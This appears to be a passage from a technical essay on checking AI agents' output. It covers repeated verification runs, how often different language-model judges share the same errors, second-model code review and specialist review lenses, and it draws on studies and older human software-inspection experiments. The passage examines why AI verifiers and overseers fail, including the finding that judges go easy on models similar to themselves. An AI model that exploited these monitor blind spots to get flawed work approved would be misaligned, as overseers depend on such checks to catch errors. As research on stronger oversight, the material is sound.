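Repeating a check also gives it more chances to reject a sound proof. GPT-5-mini rejected 7.7% of sound proofs in a single check. If every sound proof ran that risk on each check, only 38% would pass all twelve. But the balanced F1 was 0.87, which is possible only if at least 77% passed. The checks evidently kept rejecting the same sound proofs, and when that happens, repetition rejects few additional ones.

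Some of those alarms were justified. The researchers reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini had rejected a proof that human graders had marked as correct, all from a variant of the method that also examines parts of the proof. In ten cases the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed, in six the error was minor, and in four the rejection was groundless. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 rejections were groundless. The rule is therefore best suited to a verifier whose reports are usually right. A weaker verifier may still score better overall with the rule, because it missed so many errors without it, but someone has to deal with the sound proofs it rejects.

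Twelve checks cost about seven cents per proof, compared with 0.6 cents for one. The variant first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. It reached 0.85 for a fifth of the price of the twelve checks. It does more than repeat the same check, because pointing the verifier at one passage can raise its chance of catching an error there. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, go further and assign each verifier its own aspect of the output to check.

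When false rejections are capped, repeating a check helps only up to a point. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected up to 64 judgments per proof from gpt-oss-120b on university-level competition problems. They rejected a proof if its share of "reject" votes passed a threshold, set so that at most 5% of valid proofs were rejected. As the number of votes grew, the share of invalid proofs rejected rose and then leveled off. Collecting more votes gives a more precise estimate of each proof's rejection rate but doesn't change that rate. If a valid proof and an invalid one both get a "reject" vote on a tenth of runs, no threshold can separate them.

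Nie and colleagues got better results by splitting the check into separate steps. One step searches the proof, whole and in pieces, for possible errors. Another checks each alleged error separately, over repeated runs, to decide whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. With the same 5% limit, this method rejected 70% of the invalid competition proofs, compared with 38% for voting, and 58% of the invalid proofs for research-level problems, compared with 36%. The repeated runs are more useful here because each one checks only one alleged error, although the wider search probably helps too.

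### Testing whether the misses move

A team can find out whether repeating a check will help before adopting it as a practice. It needs a set of known errors, either old bugs or planted ones. It runs the check five times on each error, with a fresh context each time and the usual settings, and counts how many runs catch the error.

In the 100-error example, five runs would catch about 24 errors every time, 39 some of the time and 37 never. Pooling the runs can add the errors caught only some of the time, but it will keep missing roughly 37.

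A quicker version needs only two runs. The team takes the errors that the first run missed and measures what share of them the second run catches. If misses were random, this share would equal the verifier's ordinary recall, which is 47% in the example. The actual share there is 18%. A share near ordinary recall means that the missed errors vary between runs, so more runs are worthwhile. A share near zero means that both runs miss mostly the same errors, so the team should change the check.

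An error missed five times in a row is not necessarily a blind spot. If the verifier has a 20% chance of catching an error on each run, it will miss that error in all five runs about a third of the time, and in all ten runs about a tenth of the time. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, which would make the verifier look better than it is. The team should also run the check on some outputs it believes are sound, because pooling the runs will increase the number of false alarms if they vary from run to run.

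A good test for the web shop would be to delete the permission checks from ten old functions and run the verifier on them five times. If all five runs miss all ten deletions, a sixth run is probably a waste of money, and the shop would do better to add permissions to the rubric.

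## Errors that different models share

If five runs of one model all miss the web shop's deleted permission checks, the shop can try another company's model. A second model helps to the extent that it misses different errors. Most measurements show a large overlap between the errors that different models miss, but its size depends on the task and the pair of models.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

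The mathematical case for panels goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as more voters join. With p = 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 84% with five, 90% with nine and 98% with 25. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

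Judges can violate the independence condition without communicating, because some questions mislead most of them. Suppose each of nine judges has an 85% chance of being right on 80 questions out of 100, and a 10% chance on the other 20. Each judge averages 70%. The majority gets nearly all of the 80 questions right and nearly all of the 20 wrong, so its accuracy is about 80%, compared with 90% if the judges' errors were independent. Adding more judges like these cannot raise it above 80%.

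### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics converts error correlation into a number of independent votes. Score each judge 1 on an item it gets wrong and 0 on an item it gets right. Let σ² be the variance of these scores, assumed equal for all judges, and φ the average error correlation between two judges. The average of k judges' scores then has variance

σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

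because it combines k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of φσ², all divided by k². The average score of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

As the panel grows, n approaches a ceiling of 1/φ.

| Error correlation φ | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | none |
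| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

In the example with 20 misleading questions, φ is 0.43, so the average vote of the nine judges varies about as much as the average of two independent votes. This does not predict the panel's accuracy, which may be higher or lower than that of two independent judges.

When verifiers pool their findings instead of voting, the more useful calculation is how often they miss the same error. If two verifiers each miss a share m of the errors, and their misses have correlation φ, the probability that both miss an error is m² + φm(1 − m). With m = 40% and φ = 0.391, the pair's recall is 75%, compared with 84% if their misses were independent. The second verifier still adds 15 percentage points to the first one's 60%, so it can be well worth adding even at a correlation that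 severely weakens a large voting panel.

### Nine judges from seven companies

The 0.391 figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli gave 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened between two events. A hundred people had labeled each item in these three sets, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. In the fourth benchmark, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two responses to a prompt.

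Kohli simulated how well the panel would have done if each judge had kept its measured error rates but voted independently. For the first three sets, the simulation also allowed for some items being harder than others, with difficulty measured by disagreement among the human labelers.

| Benchmark | Effective votes | Panel's majority vote | Independent panel (simulated) | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
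| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The panel fell 8 to 22 points short of the simulation on the three inference sets and 7 points short on RewardBench. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy recovered almost none of this shortfall, and the panel never clearly beat its best member. Removing a judge from the MNLI panel raised accuracy in six of nine cases.

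All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong. When several models approve the refund change, their agreement is therefore some evidence for it, but much weaker evidence than multiplying their individual error rates would suggest.

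Kohli tried to reduce the overlap by rewording the instruction, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature, but the effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that the models' shared reasoning amplifies their shared errors.

Part of the correlation probably reflects debatable labels. People can reasonably disagree about whether one sentence implies another, and if the most common human answer is a poor one, every sensible judge will be marked wrong on that item. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the set where people disagreed most. But debatable labels can't explain all of the correlation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

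Human labelers are not fully independent by this measure either. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and found that they were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. That range is a fairer target for a panel of models than nine or ten.

The experiment did not test most of what a verifier of agent output does. Its judges answered ready-made questions without tools, and all had the same instruction. None reviewed code or an agent's work, and Kohli notes that correlations may differ for those tasks. A verifier that runs code does not rely on opinion alone, and verifiers that each look for a different kind of fault do not vote on the same question. The value of 0.391 is therefore a reason for caution about panels in general, but it is not suitable for calculations about a particular code review system.

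Newer judges have not improved the result. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models from ten companies as judges, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same three inference benchmarks. Measured by whether their answers were right or wrong, the 32 judges were worth 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes. Solving the formula for correlation gives an average error correlation of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's nine judges.

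The count is higher if the goal is to reproduce the range of human opinion instead of choosing one correct answer. Li and colleagues compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it, and found that the panel matched the human shares about as closely as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn people would. A third measure, based on how many different ways the judges depart from human opinion, gave 4.2 to 6.5. The count based on right and wrong answers is the most relevant for a verifier that passes or rejects an output.

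### Why capable models make the same mistakes

Models outside these panels also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models picked the same wrong option when both were wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where random picks among the wrong options would give 33%. It was 42% across 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where random picks would give 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, but more accurate models also agreed more often. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models did.

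Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to every option. Among 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

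The causes are less clear. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and an unusual architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it. Shared training data and methods are therefore a plausible cause, though Goel and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. Mistakes in the benchmarks' answer keys may also contribute. A strong model makes few real errors, so a larger share of its apparent errors will be on questions where the key is wrong. Another strong model will usually give the same correct answer to those questions and also be marked wrong.

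Judges are too lenient with models that share their errors. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others and found that this inflated the scores of weaker models, because the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges favored models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

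People share errors too, as Knight and Leveson showed in their 1986 test of N-version programming. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Six of the programs never failed in a million random tests, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of them. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed, and on two of those tests eight did. If the failures were unrelated, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about a tenth as many tests with more than one failure.

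Students at different universities made some of the same errors. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 tests, when about two would be expected by chance. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results when a computer rounds. More than one student checked for only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics, since the specification was clear on both points.

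Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The method fell out of wider use mainly because of its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with it again now that models can write extra versions cheaply.

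Knight and Leveson offered two explanations for shared errors, which may also apply to verifiers. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or testing may remove the one-off mistakes and leave the shared ones. If the second explanation is right, errors that survive a coding agent's own tests will be unusually hard for other models to notice, and verifiers will miss the same errors more often in finished work than in code with freshly planted bugs.

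### Does another company's model help?

Two studies seem to disagree about how much a model's maker affects which errors it shares with other models. In Kohli's MNLI data, the error correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same company and averaged 0.39 for models from different companies. *Beyond Self-Checking* reports a much wider gap, 0.77 within a family of models and 0.54 across families. That study tests Sup, a system in which nine models check one another's answers, on 1,369 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic benchmark.

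Kohli's and Sup's correlations imply different gains from choosing the second of two verifiers from another company. If each verifier misses 40% of errors, this choice would raise the pair's recall from about 74% to 75% with Kohli's correlations and from 66% to 71% with Sup's.

However, the figure of 0.54 may come from a single favorable pair. Sup AI, the company behind the system, reports exactly that correlation for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 on its project page. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, which also come from different companies, it reports 0.75, almost the same as the figure for models from the same family.

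Grok's lower accuracy probably explains part of the low correlation between its errors and Gemini's. Gemini scored 44.7% on the exam, GPT-5 Pro 39.5% and Grok 29.1%. When one model scores higher than another, it must be right on some questions where the other is wrong, so their errors cannot match perfectly. Even if Gemini had solved every question that Grok solved, the correlation could not have exceeded 0.71. The limit for Gemini and GPT-5 Pro is 0.90. The two pairs look much more alike when their correlations are measured against these limits.

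The task may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Exam questions test knowledge, and models from the same company probably share more training data. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, coming from the same company raised models' agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 points on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 2.2 points on Helm, but had no statistically significant effect when models rated résumés. Kohli's gap also grew to 0.11 on RewardBench. Kohli's panel contained only two same-company pairs (GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini, and two versions of Llama 4), too few to settle the question.

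These results suggest that sharing a maker increases overlap, by an amount that varies with the task. Differences between individual pairs are larger than this effect. Among Kohli's pairs from different companies, the correlation ranged from 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven companies had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average seven-judge panel, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. It therefore makes more sense to choose a second verifier by its measured overlap with the first than by its maker.

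Li and colleagues evaluated every possible panel of five or seven from their 32 judges. Starting with the most accurate judges, they could in every case raise both the panel's accuracy and its diversity by replacing one or two of them with models that ranked 15th or lower individually. But accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points when they optimized for diversity, and they chose and tested the panels on the same items. Gains that small, selected from thousands of candidate panels, may not hold on new items.

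Sup did gain from combining models, answering 52.15% of its exam questions correctly, 7.4 points more than its best member. Diversity alone cannot explain the gain, because Sup does more than take a majority vote. It weights parts of each answer by the probabilities the models gave to their own words, and tries again when confidence is low. A simple majority vote would lose correct answers that only one model gives. Grok 4 was the only model to solve 16 of the questions, while the more accurate GPT-5 Pro was the only one to solve nine. A weak model with unusual strengths can be valuable if the system can recognize when it is right. On 42% of the questions, no model was right.

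### Beating the average judge or the best one

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study of mixed panels, reached a more favorable conclusion than Kohli's. It compared a panel of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, with GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge. On three sets of factual questions, the judges decided whether an answer matched a reference answer. The study measured their agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

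| Question set | GPT-4 | Average panel member | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets at about an eighth to a seventh of the price, but GPT-4 was a weak baseline here. Each small model on its own also beat it on Natural Questions, and telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa on that set from 0.627 to 0.725. Verga and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was using background knowledge instead of just comparing the two answers.

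Kohli describes this study as a comparison with the average judge, but the published results also allow a comparison with the best one. The panel was clearly better than its average member. Compared with its best member, it was slightly better on two sets and slightly worse on the third. Kohli's own MNLI results are similar. The panel scored 72.0%, which was 4.5 points above the nine judges' average of 67.5% and level with the best judge.

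The two studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. A panel is a reasonable choice for someone who does not know which judge is best, and the best judge varied by dataset in both studies. In Verga and colleagues' panel, it was Haiku on two datasets and Command R on the third. In Kohli's, it was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Finding the best judge requires items with known answers. A team that has them should first test each judge individually, because the best one may match the whole panel at a fraction of the cost.

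### A second model in code review

Direct evidence on code review is less rigorous. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) points out that every reviewer in Anthropic's published process for its coding agent is a Claude model. In paddo's own process, Claude reviews a change first, and then Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews it. Claude then checks the second reviewer's findings against the code.

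Five weeks of logs contained 51 second-model reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model reported at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29, at least one confirmed bug was serious. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes and included a refund counted twice after a payment timeout, which Codex and Grok each found separately, and a local control server that accepted commands without authentication.

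paddo lists several weaknesses in these numbers. The first reviews ran at medium effort. Some code changed between the two reviews, so a few bugs were new instead of missed. A single large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with serious findings. A small model extracted the counts from the logs, and paddo only spot-checked them.

The log also has no comparison with a second Claude review of the same changes. Another run of the same model would have found some bugs that the first run missed by chance, so not all of the 29 serious catches show that a different model was needed. Claude also decided which findings were real, and it may have wrongly discarded some that fell within its own blind spots.

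Some of paddo's other tests do separate blind spots from bad luck, although they involve writing code instead of reviewing it. In these tests, paddo had models redo real changes from an existing codebase and graded the results with the original fix's tests. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four of its runs, each at a different effort setting, while Claude Sonnet never left it out in 80 runs. But on one of the changes, every model from every company failed.

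The web shop could run the missing comparison on its own old bugs. It would take the code containing errors that the first verifier missed and give it to a fresh run of the same model and, separately, to another company's model. If the fresh run catches 18% of those errors and the other model catches 30%, switching models catches 12 percentage points more than rerunning the same one. The shop should also count each reviewer's false alarms.

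## Giving each verifier a different thing to look for

Another way to catch errors that a verifier keeps missing is to give the same model a different job. A verifier told only to review the web shop's refund change may never check who can press the refund button. The same model will probably find a missing permission check if its only job is to list every way to start a refund and cite the line that checks permission for each one. A verifier's lens is the kind of fault it looks for or the way it checks.

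### Dividing the check

The first step is to list the ways the output could be wrong. A change to a shop's refund code, for example, could calculate the wrong amount, let the wrong people issue refunds, break other code that calls the same function, or come with tests that would pass even if the code were wrong. The shop's past bugs are a good source for this list, because the people who write and review its code have already missed them once.

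An agent can also draft the list. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that explores a repository and then writes a checklist for scoring patches without running any tests. In comparisons between a patch that passed the real tests and one that failed them, the passing patch scored higher about 89% of the time. The method did much worse if the agent wrote the checklist without exploring the repository first. Scoring with the checklists also revealed unnecessary edits and unhandled edge cases in patches that passed the tests.

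Each verifier then gets one entry from the list and a way to check it. Lenses can differ in the fault, the procedure, the tool or the source of information:

| What differs | Instruction to the verifier | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | List every way to start a refund and cite the line that checks permission for it | Anyone can press the refund button |
| Procedure | Empty the refund function and rerun the tests | The test passes with no refund code at all |
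| Tool | Run the code against a fake payment provider that times out once | A $40 refund counts as $80 |
| Source | Compare the retries with the provider's documentation | The provider treats a retry as a new refund |

When the cause of a failure is unknown, Anthropic recommends dividing the investigation by source. One agent forms theories from the logs, another from the files and a third from the data, so that all three aren't misled by the same piece of evidence. To check a report, it suggests having one agent list the factual claims and a separate agent check each claim. A further agent can then judge the quality of the sources.

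An instruction such as "check the security of this change" names a topic but gives the verifier little guidance on what to look for, so it will mostly check for the security problems it would have checked for anyway. A more specific instruction might require it to cite a line of code for every way of starting a refund. The verifier then has to go through them one at a time, and a missing line number is easy to spot.

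One verifier could also work through the whole list. This takes less compute when the list is short, since every extra verifier has to read the change again, but the verifier may stop early if the list is long. In Anthropic's example, Claude deals with 35 of the 50 items in a security review and declares the job done.

### What one lens adds to the 100 errors

In the earlier example of an output with 100 errors, one run of a general verifier catches 47. Forty of the 100 are blind spots, which it catches only 2% of the time. Suppose the team adds a second verifier that looks for something different and has a 50% chance of catching each of those 40 errors, but never catches any of the other 60. Together the two verifiers catch 66 errors, about as many as ten runs of the general verifier.

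| Runs | Total runs | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| General verifier once | 1 | 47 |
| General verifier twice | 2 | 56 |
| General verifier once, lens once | 2 | 66 |
| General verifier three times | 3 | 60 |
| General verifier twice, lens once | 3 | 75 |
| General verifier ten times | 10 | 67 |

If the general verifier catches error i with probability p_i and the lens catches it with probability q_i, adding the lens catches Σ(1 − p_i)q_i more errors on average, where (1 − p_i) is the probability that the general verifier missed error i. A second general run catches Σ(1 − p_i)p_i more, which is about 9 errors here, compared with nearly 20 for the lens.

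This lens catches only 20 of the 100 errors on its own, so a team that ranked its verifiers by recall would throw it out. But each of the two verifiers tends to catch what the other misses, which makes their error correlation negative, at about −0.45. The pair therefore catches more errors than two verifiers with the same recalls and unrelated errors would.

However, the 50% figure is generous, because real work has many kinds of blind spots and a permissions lens can only address those involving permissions. If only four of the 40 involve permissions, even a perfect permissions lens catches fewer than four additional errors, less than half as many as a second general run. It may still be the better choice if a missing permission check would harm the shop far more than the other errors. Otherwise, a lens is worth running only if it targets a fault that is both fairly common and often missed.

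### Rewordings and personas

Changing the prompt doesn't necessarily change which errors a verifier catches. When Kohli reworded the judges' instruction, for example, the panel's effective number of votes stayed almost the same. A persona, such as "you are a veteran security auditor", gives the model a character to play but no procedure to follow. It might lead the model to look for faults it would otherwise have ignored, or it might only change the tone of the review.

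*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that is the best-known evidence for personas. Models discussed which of two chatbot answers was better on 80 open-ended questions, and their verdicts were compared with the majority view of three people. A single ChatGPT judge agreed with the people on 53.8% of the questions. Two ChatGPT agents with the same role description also scored 53.8%, while two with different personas scored 60%. Chan and colleagues concluded that different roles are essential.

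That conclusion rests on five questions out of 80. The experiment also set the temperature to 0, so two agents with identical prompts had little chance to differ. The agents debated instead of checking separately, and in the main setup they spoke in turn, each seeing what the others had said. When three agents with different personas gave their views simultaneously in each round, accuracy was only 55%, one question better than the single judge. Some of the benefit may have come from speaking in turn.

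Newer results on personas are less favorable. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) has models criticize research papers before submission and measures how many of the human reviewers' criticisms they also make. It tested eight personas, each with its own focus, and calls their benefit for coverage "unproven". In one experiment, each persona had a fixed quota of criticisms to fill. The first criticisms in each pool covered more than before, but the system rejected 74.5% of the criticisms as duplicates, and no pool reached the planned 512.

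Criticisms from two models covered many more of the human reviewers' issues than criticisms from one. Pools of 512 criticisms from DeepSeek alone covered 44.9% of the issues, while mixed pools from DeepSeek and another model, Sol, covered 76.4%. In another experiment, DeepSeek alone reached 42.3% with only 32 criticisms per paper. The two experiments may have used different papers, but the small increase suggests that asking one model for more criticisms soon stops helping much.

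*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) also found a larger gain from changing the model. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%, but capability may explain part of the gain, because some of the replacement reviews came from GPT-5.4, which is newer than the other models. In a small case study in the appendix, reviews by one model from different perspectives produced partly different findings, but reviews by different models overlapped less. However, one of the models reported no findings, so its overlap with the others was necessarily zero, and the case study is weak evidence on whether perspectives or models matter more.

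### Twenty verifiers and two models

In the most detailed experiment with lenses, Lifshitz and colleagues used them to choose among candidates. They built 20 "aspect verifiers", ten on Gemini 1.5 Flash and the same ten on GPT-4o-mini. On both models, four verifiers each checked one aspect step by step: the mathematics, the logic, the facts or the unit conversions. The other six all checked general correctness, so they differed in procedure rather than in the kind of fault they looked for. For instance, one gave a direct yes or no, while others summarized the solution first, explained it differently, or looked for edge cases or common mistakes.

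For each question, a model wrote 16 candidate answers. Every verifier approved or rejected each candidate, and the candidate with the most approvals won. For each benchmark, the researchers chose the subset of the 20 verifiers that gave the best average result on a separate set of 64 to 100 practice questions: six for the competition problems in MATH, eight for the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro, seven for the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, and 14 for the programming tasks in HumanEval.

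The method usually improved accuracy. On MATH, it raised Gemini 1.5 Pro from 64.7% with a single answer to 72.7%, and GPT-4o from 68.3% to 76.3%, even though smaller models did the checking. On HumanEval, GPT-4o fell from 94% to 92%. The usual alternative is to take the most common of the 16 answers, which needs no verifier. Across eight answer-writing models and four benchmarks, using verifiers was more accurate than this in 25 of 32 cases, equally accurate in one and less accurate in six. GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers in five of those six.

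Adding verifiers generally improved accuracy. Lifshitz and colleagues averaged accuracy over every possible combination of verifiers at each size, from one verifier to the full subset. Compared with a single answer and no verifier, accuracy rose by up to 10 points for large models and up to 20 for small ones. The gains shrank as the number of verifiers grew, and in some cases accuracy fell before it rose.

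Those comparisons don't account for the extra calls. With six verifiers on MATH, each candidate takes seven calls, one to write it and six to check it, so 256 calls can produce 256 unchecked answers or about 36 checked ones. Lifshitz and colleagues plotted accuracy against the total number of calls, with Gemini 1.5 Flash writing up to 256 candidates per problem. With few calls, the aspect verifiers did worse than taking the most common answer or using a reward model (a model trained to score answers). With many calls, they did better, reaching 69% while the other two methods leveled off at around 61%. The graph has no curve for repeating one verifier, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from using different lenses.

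A separate test made that comparison with the same number of checks. It replaced the chosen subset with its best verifier, run as many times as the subset had members.

| Model writing the answers | MMLU-Pro: different verifiers | MMLU-Pro: one repeated | GPQA: different verifiers | GPQA: one repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.7% | 66.3% | 42% | 39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.3% | 71.0% | 49% | 55% |
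| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 64.7% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.0% | 59% | 58% |

On MMLU-Pro, different verifiers scored higher in every comparison, but by an average of only 1.2 points. The largest gap, 2.3 points, was seven questions out of 300. On GPQA, they ranged from 8 points better to 6 points worse. That test had only 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of five points, and differences of this size could easily be chance.

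The comparison also changes the base model along with the lens, because the varied subsets contain verifiers on both models while the repeated verifier uses only one. Another of the paper's experiments shows that the choice of base model can matter a lot. When Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the MATH answers, it scored 59.0% with only its own verifiers and 66.0% with verifiers from both models. GPT-4o-mini scored higher with only its own verifiers, at 76.0% compared with 73.0%. Both differences are larger than any between varied and repeated verifiers on MMLU-Pro.

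The chosen subsets are another reason to doubt that the lenses worked as their names suggest. The subset for MATH included a verifier for unit conversions but neither of the verifiers for mathematical correctness. Both unit-conversion verifiers were also in the subset for programming tasks, which rarely involve converting units. Luck probably influenced the selection because there were so few practice questions, and a verifier told to look at units may read the whole solution anyway. The experiment is good evidence that several verifiers can help choose a better answer, but weak evidence that giving them different lenses works better than repeating the best one.

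### Four specialists for code

The first version of *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) used four specialists to check code, one each for correctness, security, performance and style. All four were rule-based programs rather than LLMs, and they analyzed the code without running it. The security specialist, for example, searched for patterns such as passwords in the code. The paper reports that combining specialists raised accuracy from 32.8% with one to 72.4% with four.

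The 32.8% is the average of the four specialists working alone. The test used 29 pieces of code, 24 of which had bugs. The correctness specialist caught 19 of the bugs, the security specialist caught one, and the performance and style specialists caught none. All four together caught 18, one fewer than the correctness specialist alone, and raised the same number of false alarms. The best pair, correctness and performance, caught 20.

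Rajan also gives a mathematical argument for specialists. Let B be whether the code has a bug, and let A₁ and A₂ be what two verifiers report. The information that the reports carry about the bug is

I(A₁, A₂; B) = I(A₁; B) + I(A₂; B | A₁)

The last term is the information the second report adds once the first is known, and it can't be negative. But this is true of any two verifiers, including two runs of the same one, so it doesn't show that specialists work better than repeated runs. The rule for combining the reports can also discard information. This system averaged the four specialists' scores, with weights, as part of its decision, which probably explains how adding three specialists could make it miss a bug that the first one had caught.

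The specialists' scores had low correlations, from 0.05 to 0.25, which the paper presents as confirmation that they detect different bugs. But a specialist that almost never reports anything will also have a low correlation with the others, so low correlation is useful only if both verifiers catch a reasonable number of errors.

Rajan has since revised the paper, now titled *Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?*, and now concludes that they do not. The specialists in the new version are models prompted with different roles. Four of them did not beat a single model judge, while averaging three runs of that judge gave better results at a lower cost. Of the experiments with models described here, this comes closest to directly comparing lenses with repetition, and its results favor repetition.

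The result is evidence against assigning verifiers broad roles such as "security" and "performance" when the question is whether the code works. It doesn't cover a verifier that follows a specific procedure for finding a fault the general check is known to miss, and it doesn't measure how many separate errors each reviewer finds. If all four specialists have to give an overall verdict on the same code, three of them may be answering a question outside their specialty.

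### What happened when people divided the work

Software engineers have tried the same idea with human reviewers. In a software inspection, several reviewers read a document separately and then meet to combine the faults they found. Most reviewers either read however they liked or all used the same checklist. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) suspected that both methods made reviewers look for the same things and miss the same faults. They gave each member of a three-person team a different "scenario", a set of procedures for finding one class of fault. One looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

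In the experiment, 48 graduate students inspected documents describing what a program should do. Teams using scenarios found a larger share of the faults than teams using a shared checklist or no method, and the checklist worked no better than no method. Reviewers with scenarios were better at finding the faults they had been told to look for and no worse at finding others. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with professional developers in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, and scenarios again performed best.

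The finding about other faults is encouraging, because a lens could narrow a reviewer's attention. But the scenario teams had both a division of labor and more systematic procedures than the other teams, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two helped. A team whose three members all followed the same good procedure might have done nearly as well.

Basili and colleagues tested a related method, perspective-based reading, on professional developers at NASA in 1996. One reader reviews the document as a designer, another as a tester and a third as a user. This goes further than a persona because each reader has to produce something from the document, such as a rough design, a set of test cases or a description of how someone would use the system. A tester who can't write a test for a requirement has found a problem with it. Teams that read this way covered more of the defects than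 teams using their usual method.

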